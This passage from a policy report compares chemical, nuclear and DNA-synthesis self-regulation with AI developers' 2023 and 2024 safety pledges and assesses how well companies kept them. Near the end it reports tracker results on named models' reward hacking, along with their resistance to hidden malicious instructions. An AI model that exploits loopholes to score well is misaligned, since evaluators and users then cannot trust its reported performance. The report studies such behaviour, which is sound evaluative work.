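Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by the cost of keeping each promise. Preventing accidents depends heavily on senior managers' attention, and it saves the company money on insurance and legal claims. Workers also want safe plants. The programme helped to hold managers' attention because chief executives had to sign safety reports and then face their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and a company may earn nothing by releasing less of a pollutant that the law doesn't limit.

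The accident result matters more for catastrophic risk. Bhopal was a sudden loss of control, and the process-safety accidents in the data, which include chemical leaks, fires and explosions, most resemble it. Routine pollution can do great harm, but it accumulates slowly and leaves time to respond. Even so, the accident result is weak evidence about the risk of another Bhopal. Disasters on that scale are too rare for a study to measure their rate, and a company can reduce common accidents without addressing the causes of rare, enormous ones. The data also cover only plants in the United States, whereas the gas at Bhopal escaped from an American company's plant abroad.

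If the explanation is right, AI developers should find it easiest to keep promises about failures that would hurt them directly, such as the theft of an unreleased model or an AI agent that wrecks the company's own systems. Promises to prevent misuse look more like the pollution code, because most of the harm falls on strangers and the safeguards may reduce sales. The chemical industry also differs from AI in that government safety inspectors could visit and fine plants whether or not their owners had joined Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation, but their study can't show what the same promises would have achieved without the inspectors.

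### Sixteen years to compulsory certification

The trade association tightened the programme slowly. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but didn't judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and chose who saw it. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through the review.

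Meanwhile, the association increased pressure on its members. In 1996 the board gave them until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and it began showing a committee the names of slow companies. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the list with them, but not with the public.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement for every participant to obtain independent certification to 2005, 16 years after the programme began. Academic criticism may have helped improve the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the improvement. Chemical Processing, a trade publication, called the programme's evolution "remarkable", given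 that it may have begun as a defence against regulation. The pollution and accident studies above use data from 2001 or earlier, so their results, good and bad, describe the programme before certification became compulsory.

King and Lenox argued that punishment should come from "informed outsiders", because a trade association is poorly placed to discipline the companies that fund it. They contrasted Responsible Care with self-regulation in nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry's own organization.

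### When one company's accident hurts the rest

Barnett and King offer an explanation, based on share prices, for why companies kept paying for a programme that apparently did little for pollution. They examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For the five days after each accident, they compared the share price movements of 735 firms with chemical operations with what the wider market's movements would predict.

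Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%. After the programme began, it was negligible. Barnett and King looked for evidence that investors were simply forgetting Bhopal over time and found none. The loss shrank because accidents at members' plants no longer lowered other firms' share prices as much. Non-members' shares were protected as much as members' shares.

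Outsiders therefore benefited from the programme without contributing to it. In the previous section's model of a self-enforcing pledge, two of five developers leave for this reason, but the number of firms in Responsible Care grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. In *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, Lenox (2006) analysed ten years of data and also found that firms took part to sustain an institution that benefited the whole industry, rather than to gain something reserved for members. This suggests that a pledge can survive when a firm stays out, although Responsible Care required little of its members, who could stay in good standing without cutting their pollution.

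Barnett and King think the programme calmed investors mainly through communication. Members opened their plants to visitors, told neighbours about risks in advance and helped each other respond to emergencies. Barnett and King didn't measure any of this directly, and greater safety may have contributed. If publicity was the main reason investors were calmer, the programme could even have made plants less safe. A company whose shares fall whenever a rival has an accident has a strong reason to press that rival to be careful. If good public relations prevent that fall, the company has less reason to do so, even if the plants are as dangerous as before.

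AI developers' reputations may be less closely tied together than those of chemical companies were. Nash argues that the public tends to lump together firms that sell mainly to other firms. The leading AI companies sell directly to the public under well-known names, so people may find it easier to blame only the company at fault. A catastrophe could change that quickly. Investors hardly connected one chemical company's accidents with another's until Bhopal, so the motive for collective action became strong only after thousands of people had died.

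### Reaching the companies outside

Barnett and King found no clear evidence that the programme reduced the effect of accidents at non-members' plants. Members who worried about the industry's reputation therefore had a reason to make outsiders safer too, and their contracts gave them some power to do so. Responsible Care required them to check the companies that distributed their chemicals. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members that found wide differences in how seriously they took the programme inside their own plants. Some said it had changed little, while others had reorganised around it. Yet all 16 had set up audits of the firms that transported their products, and a few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

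Chemical distributors wrote their own code in 1991, after manufacturers had asked about their environmental practices. It became stricter than Responsible Care, which had inspired it, partly because distributors were tired of being inspected separately by every supplier. In 1998 their association voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine companies that refused. Expulsion was a more serious threat to distributors because their customers and suppliers cared about their safety records.

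Signatories can put this kind of pressure only on non-signatories that need something from them. An AI developer that rents computing power from a signatory, or sells its models through a signatory's cloud service, is in much the same position as a chemical distributor. But a rival with its own data centres doesn't depend on signatories for computing power, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can reach users without their help.

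## Nuclear power and gene synthesis: an industry with no outsiders and one with many

Chemical companies could stay out of Responsible Care, and members that performed badly kept their membership. American nuclear operators set up a stricter body after an accident in their industry, and all of them joined. Companies that make DNA to order also have a safety body, but some have never joined it, and someone seeking dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't check its orders.

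### How the nuclear institute works

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Little radiation escaped, but *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), calls the accident the industry's "first significant wake-up call" and lists problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979, and every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

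After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies feared that another accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. The political scientist Rees named his book about how the industry changed, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament. The companies also share some of the financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Since 1975, the law has also required all reactor operators to contribute if the damage exceeds the insurance of the plant concerned, so a careful company may have to pay for a careless one's accident.

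INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team combines INPO staff with engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, who know from experience where to look for hidden faults in a badly run plant. Slides from the Washington think tank CSIS describe these reviews as "intrusive" and as judging performance against a standard of excellence rather than legal compliance. Utilities help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision.

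After each visit, INPO rates the plant. It keeps its reports confidential, but its president shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at a yearly meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant faces the people whose companies could suffer for it. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and CSIS lists leadership changes and even shutdowns as possible results. The rating also affects what the owner pays for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer.

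Some members resisted INPO in its first five years. The utilities responded by having senior executives review the institute and giving it more authority, whereas a trade association might have relaxed its demands to avoid conflict.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, showed INPO's limits. In a December 1984 evaluation, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and described the problems as "longstanding", according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by TMIA, a local watchdog group. The next year an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation. On 31 March 1987, after learning that operators regularly slept on shift, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the board that the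 company's top managers were at fault, and the president and the chairman both left in 1988.

INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but it couldn't close the plant, and because its reports were confidential, people living nearby couldn't use them to press the company. The NRC had the power to act but was slow to use it. Executives lost their jobs over INPO's criticism only after the reactors were idle and losing the company money. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite the case as evidence that INPO saw the trouble before the regulator acted, though critics can reply that the trouble continued until the NRC stepped in.

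### Whether the plants became safer

American nuclear plants became more reliable, producing nearly 90% of their maximum output in 2000, up from a little under 60% in 1980. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but operators have fewer emergencies to handle when a plant seldom breaks down.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if meltdowns happened at random about once every 16 years, a gap of 47 years would still occur about one time in twenty. Meltdowns, like chemical disasters on the scale of Bhopal, are the accidents that matter most, but they are too rare for us to estimate reliably how often they happen.

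INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the regulator's. After Three Mile Island, the NRC rewrote its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning, and stationed more of its own inspectors at the plants. Operators were also gaining experience, and in the 1990s competition in electricity markets gave many owners a stronger reason to keep their reactors running. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but they can't do that with INPO because every utility joined at about the same time. Complete coverage makes the institute strong, but it also makes its effect almost impossible to measure. The NRC and INPO even jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which came out in May 2026.

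*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about frontier AI, calls nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". It cites Rees and other case histories, which are good evidence of how INPO gained influence over its members but weaker evidence of how many accidents it prevented. The article also treats the NRC's power to revoke licences as an important recourse when peer pressure fails. It adds that some scholars think self-regulation has lasted in the industry only because of the constant threat of stricter regulation.

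### The consortium of DNA suppliers

A laboratory can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Researchers use this service to develop vaccines and drugs, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. To prevent this, careful suppliers compare each order with a database of pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, an employee finds out who the customer is and what the DNA is for, then decides whether to fill the order.

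Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the early 2000s. In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that many companies screened their orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to get sensible regulation in place before anything bad happened, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

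Three years later, the suppliers nearly settled on a weaker standard. A group of German firms had almost finished a code that required human experts to review suspicious orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, then proposed a purely automatic check, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics attacked the automatic check, and the two companies withdrew their proposal by September 2009. In November they joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol also required human review. The American government published its own draft guidance eight days later, so the suppliers may have had regulators in mind when they set their standard.

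The consortium now has 36 members with about 80% of the world market, according to Berman's *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026). But when the consortium began, the trade magazine GEN reported that its five founders alone produced 80% of all synthesized genes. Membership has since grown sevenfold, so the unchanged figure suggests that people are repeating a rough estimate. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, says only that members have the majority of the world's capacity.

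A firm's nationality does not determine whether it is an outsider. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that China has no national rules or guidance on screening, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the consortium and say they screen. The paper describes smaller suppliers as the ones that screen inconsistently.

Companies had to show they could screen before joining the consortium, but not again afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Berman finds that members have no formal accountability and comply mainly because they care about their reputations and their peers' opinion. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers failed, including 12 members. Since only two suppliers passed, members can't have done much better than non-members on this test. The consortium called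 the test misleading and said its members had screened correctly.

### Why one careless supplier is enough

Screening orders puts a DNA supplier at a disadvantage. The price of DNA has fallen steadily while the experts who investigate suspicious orders have remained expensive, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs. Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen may then win the order. This displaces risk, because the orders most likely to move to a careless company are the ones a careful company refused.

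Suppose members have 80% of the market and refuse every dangerous order. If malicious buyers choose a supplier at random and give up after one refusal, the consortium stops 80% of them. If they keep trying other suppliers, it stops none. Berman calls this a weakest-link problem.

The consortium still has some value against a determined buyer. Each refusal delays the buyer and gives the supplier a chance to alert the police, and some would-be attackers will lack the patience or knowledge to try again. A refusal is more useful if other suppliers hear about it, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for a legal safe harbour for companies that share such information, though warnings still wouldn't reach suppliers that don't take part.

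Getting a sequence is also only one step in making a pathogen, and experts disagree about how much the difficulty of the other steps protects the public. Epstein and colleagues describe one school that considers screening requirements largely for show and another that fears an engineered pandemic. If the first school is right, the gap in the consortium's coverage matters little.

### From voluntary screening to conditions on public money

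American officials began with voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and wouldn't need a new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final version in 2010. Some people in the industry complained that it was weaker than what companies already did. A 2015 review found that suppliers widely followed it, but suggested the government could create a stronger incentive by requiring the researchers it funds to buy only from companies that screen.

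The Biden administration adopted that idea. From April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that declared they met a government standard. The scheme relied on suppliers' own declarations because officials had not yet produced the planned methods for testing them. President Trump revoked the order behind the scheme in January 2025, and in May he ordered a replacement by August. The replacement arrived 15 months late, and in the meantime some researchers didn't know which rules applied.

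The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. It will take full effect in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will approve the screening systems and test both the systems and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

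This gives the government power over suppliers through their customers. Berman cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers, and Mehta and Hopkins put American purchases at 30–40% of the world total. If federally funded customers spend as much as the others, the policy directly covers between 22% and 30% of world purchases. It could reach further, because a supplier that must screen some customers' orders may find it simpler to screen them all. But a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening, and the policy doesn't require it to.

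Congress could close that gap. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Neither that bill nor a similar one in the House had passed when NTI wrote on 12 November. The European Union is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. As of April 2026, Berman knew of no country that had made screening compulsory.

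Many suppliers want such a law. Gammack says that the present arrangement is "largely an honor system" and that one company's failure can undermine everyone else's work. These suppliers also have a commercial motive, since a law would make their competitors pay a cost the suppliers already pay. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the cost more easily and may benefit at the expense of small ones. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, but the suppliers may still be right about the danger.

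### When self-regulation has worked

| | American nuclear operators | DNA suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every operator | Perhaps 80% of the world market |
| Inspection | Repeated visits by INPO staff and people from other utilities | A test on joining, with no later test required as of 2022 |
| Sanction | Embarrassment in front of other chief executives, higher insurance costs, pressure on the board, and closure by the NRC | Damage to reputation and, from October 2027, loss of federally funded American customers |
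| Effect of one careless company | Endangers its own plant and neighbours first, then the whole industry's future | Can supply buyers whom every other company has refused |

INPO had four advantages: all the companies joined, experienced inspectors watched them at work, an insurer and a regulator could punish those that ignored the inspectors, and each company stood to lose a great deal from another's accident. Responsible Care had only the last of these to any great extent. DNA suppliers also share a reputation, but so far nobody has inspected them regularly or punished them. Since INPO is a single case, nobody can tell which of its advantages it needed, though the Peach Bottom shutdown suggests that it needed the regulator.

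INPO's members also faced little competitive pressure to skimp on safety, unlike DNA suppliers, which compete for every order. In the 1980s an American utility sold most of its electricity in its own territory, at prices that state officials set to cover its costs. It lost no customers by spending more on training or telling another utility about a near miss.

Even the nuclear industry had outsiders in other countries. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, operators around the world founded an international association that sends similar teams of peers to plants in many countries. No global regulator backs the association. A reactor abroad could still damage the American industry's reputation, but it couldn't take a customer that an American plant had turned away.

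Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and large, with expensive facilities that would be difficult to hide. A disaster at one would probably bring strict regulation for all. This may be why AI governance researchers find the comparison attractive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" about borrowing from proven frameworks, including incident reports and proof from developers that risks are below a set limit. But AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers, so a frank report of a near miss may help a rival. Developers don't need a licence to train models in the United States, so no regulator there can revoke one. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would add outside testing, but as planned, if a member ignored the results, there would be no equivalent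 of the NRC to enforce them.

For misuse, AI is closer to DNA synthesis than to nuclear power. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can examine each request and refuse a suspicious customer, as a careful DNA supplier does, but the customer can then try another developer. Governments have less power as buyers in AI, since most users are private businesses and individuals who don't depend on federal grants.

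An open-weight model is more like a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can alter it until it complies.

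## The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024: what the signatories did

Nobody inspected the companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024, and nobody could fine or expel them for breaking their word. The same was true in the early years of Responsible Care. Outsiders have had to judge the companies mainly by what they chose to publish.

### What the White House signatories promised

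The 16 companies signed in three rounds between July 2023 and July 2024, but all made essentially the same eight promises. The promises suited a few signatories badly, because those companies largely didn't develop models and so had few weights to protect. The table gives an example of what each promise required and the average score Wang and colleagues gave the companies for it.

| Promise | Example of what it asked for | Average score |
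|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have independent experts attack major new models | 35% |
| Sharing information | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities | 53% |
| Securing model weights | Give access only to staff whose jobs require it | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | Include AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | Watermark images and audio | 92% |
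| Public reporting | Publish a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance privacy and protect children | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | Support work on climate change or cancer detection | 35% |

The bug bounty promise is easy to check, because outsiders can see whether a company's programme covers its AI systems. The promise to restrict access to weights is just as specific, but outsiders can't see who has access. The promise to "advance privacy" is too vague to check.

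The promises also covered only some models. In the July 2023 version, they applied only to models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4, so a company had promised nothing about a new model weaker than GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. In both versions, companies promised a full red-teaming programme with outside experts only for major public releases. That promise didn't cover models a company used only internally, although a loss of control could begin during internal use.

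### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The average overstates how well the companies did on catastrophic risk. Fourteen received full marks for watermarking, many because they made no images or audio and so had nothing to mark. Without the four watermarking questions, the average drops to about 47%. It is under 40% on the 12 questions that matter most for catastrophic risk, which cover red-teaming, sharing information, securing model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. Even that figure includes a point that every company earned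 by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for all the dangers on the White House list, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. This promise matters a great deal for preventing misuse, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two-thirds. One of the study's own tables shows Palantir with full marks instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23%.

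These figures measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that because at least one company had disclosed something about each security measure, the others could have too. The true level of security could be much higher than 17%, or no higher.

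A high score can mislead as well. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores may also be out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of large models became less transparent in 2025, after improving the year before.

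A promise is easier to check when it involves someone outside the company who will notice if it isn't kept. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The testers knew whether they had received a model, so nobody had to infer compliance from company websites.

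### What the Seoul signatories promised

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them and say what it will do if a model reaches one. Each company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below a threshold.

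The signatories also accepted, as current best practice, a list of practices that closely follows the eight White House promises. As a result, companies that had never signed those promises, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, took on much the same duties.

It is far easier to check whether a company published a document by a set date than whether it protected children. The promise to hold back models that reach a risk threshold is also harder to check than the promise to publish, because each company judges its own compliance and could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

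The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap because it includes only models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer that always trails the leaders by a few months, as makers of open-weight models usually do, could argue that the commitments cover none of its models, however dangerous they become.

Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much that is commercially sensitive.

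### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the 16 signatories, had already published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the others in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from around the time of the Paris summit includes six more finished frameworks from the original signatories and a draft from xAI. The table combines that version with a later one.

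| What the company published | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework by the time of the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework by around the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A draft for Paris and a fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
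| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 met the deadline or came close, and xAI was late. Four more companies joined after the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A comparison of the lists suggests they were Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. Magic and Nvidia have published frameworks, but METR found none from 01.AI or MiniMax.

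The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and reported a week after the Paris summit that most of the 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise. It listed Meta with Mistral and xAI among those that fell short, although Meta had published a framework. A company fails this test if its framework is incomplete or if it published nothing, so most companies failed even though most had published a framework.

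### xAI's missed deadline and Google's late documents

The draft that xAI released in February 2025 was eight pages long, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, and consisted largely of placeholders. The company gave itself until 10 May to publish a final version but missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing the Midas Project's findings. A fuller version appeared in August, six months after the Seoul deadline, and included a clear risk threshold, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

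In the meantime, xAI released its new flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025 without the usual safety report, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and dangers. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had never joined the White House commitments but had promised at Seoul to disclose such information. Because xAI had missed its deadlines, its policy for deciding whether a model was safe to release was still a draft when Grok 4 came out.

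Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later. British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that the early version was an experimental release, that it had tested the model for safety and that it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text didn't settle the argument, because it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model and doesn't specify whether an experimental version counts as a release.

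A similar argument followed an update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning. Google at first relied on evaluations of an earlier model, then said further tests had confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Model Republic to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its test results. That would be a much smaller lapse than publishing nothing, but outsiders couldn't have used the results to object before the release.

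### What is in the frameworks

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

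These scores are low, but the researchers acknowledge that the field is young and that older industries inspired the criteria. A more informative figure is 54%, which a hypothetical company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. The typical framework achieved only a third of what other AI companies had already shown to be possible.

The signatories had agreed in Seoul that people should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In these results, however, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider". Outsiders can't predict from such a policy what the company will do, or show afterwards that it did the wrong thing.

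Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach but must publicly explain why, so an unexplained change is a breach even if it is sensible.

The study assessed documents and not behaviour. A company may do more than its framework requires, or less.

### The latest scores

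The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Grades run from F to A+, which is worth 4.3 points.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Overall grade | Points | Grade for frameworks |
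|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 | F |

No company scored above a C+. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company's framework had thresholds, but no procedure linked them to release decisions. xAI has since issued a new version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, after the reviewers' cut-off date.

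Even the leading companies fell short of what they had promised at Seoul. The signatories had agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, the part of their frameworks closest to the Seoul promise to hold back. Two years after Seoul, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while the institute described OpenAI, Google and xAI as still doing so. The institute could not check what companies told it.

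The grades warrant caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about ordinary business risks, but malicious users won't add controls, and the objection doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. The index also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so the two assessments don't independently confirm each other.

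Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to compare how models behave as autonomous agents. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two of Anthropic's Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading.

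All four of these companies signed at Seoul, so one can infer very little about how a model will behave from its developer's signature. Open-weight models from Nvidia and Z.ai, which signed, and from Moonshot, which isn't on METR's list of signatories, were all among the worst for reward hacking. A developer that can't stop its model from exploiting loopholes has less reason to trust it with dangerous work, even though cheating on a test is not itself a catastrophe.

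### The Chinese developers

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, and 01.AI and MiniMax appear to have joined later. None of the three has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, and they have no frameworks either.

Zhipu signed and Alibaba didn't, but they work under the same government and their scores on the index differ by only a hundredth of a point. The reviewers thought that both companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety work. One reviewer called complete deference to the government "complete passivity". But a company that obeys binding rules isn't necessarily less safe than one that writes its own policy and then weakens it. The missing frameworks show only that outsiders can't see what these companies would do about severe risks that the rules don't cover.

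Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nobody in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it.

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and other Chinese companies made a set of AI Safety Commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be open about what their models can and can't do. METR links to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. Looking only at who signed in Seoul therefore makes Chinese and Western companies' promises seem more different than they are. But a year and a half after DeepSeek made its commitments, reviewers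 gave it an F for risk assessment because they found almost nothing to assess.

### What the pledges changed

The clearest effect of the Seoul commitments was that more companies published safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that only four companies had done so by September 2024, four months after the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 had published or announced one by November 2025, and that more than half of these frameworks dated from 2025. Of the 13 original signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven later published one. Every framework on METR's list comes from a company that signed.

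The pledge probably caused much of this, given the timing. Several companies published their frameworks shortly before the Paris summit, and Amazon and the Emirati company G42 had no obvious commercial reason to finish theirs at about the same time. California's law came later, but the European Union had already passed its AI Act, so companies that sell there may have been preparing for legal duties. Some might have published within a year or two anyway, in which case the pledge made them publish sooner.

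The White House commitments set no date and required no particular document, so nobody can identify a comparable month when the signatories' behaviour changed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the commitments and the other ten companies 41%, but the members were also the largest and most advanced developers, with the most to report and the most staff to do the reporting.

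Evidence that either pledge changed how companies build and release models is much weaker. On the Future of Life Institute's index, the seven Seoul signatories average 1.45 points and the two non-signatories 0.67. But three of the seven already had frameworks by the time of the summit. The other four, whose practices the pledge had more room to change, average 0.80, barely above the non-signatories. The reviewers also gave some companies credit just for signing, which may account for even this small difference. The comparison covers few companies, and both non-signatories are in China, so it can't rule out an effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

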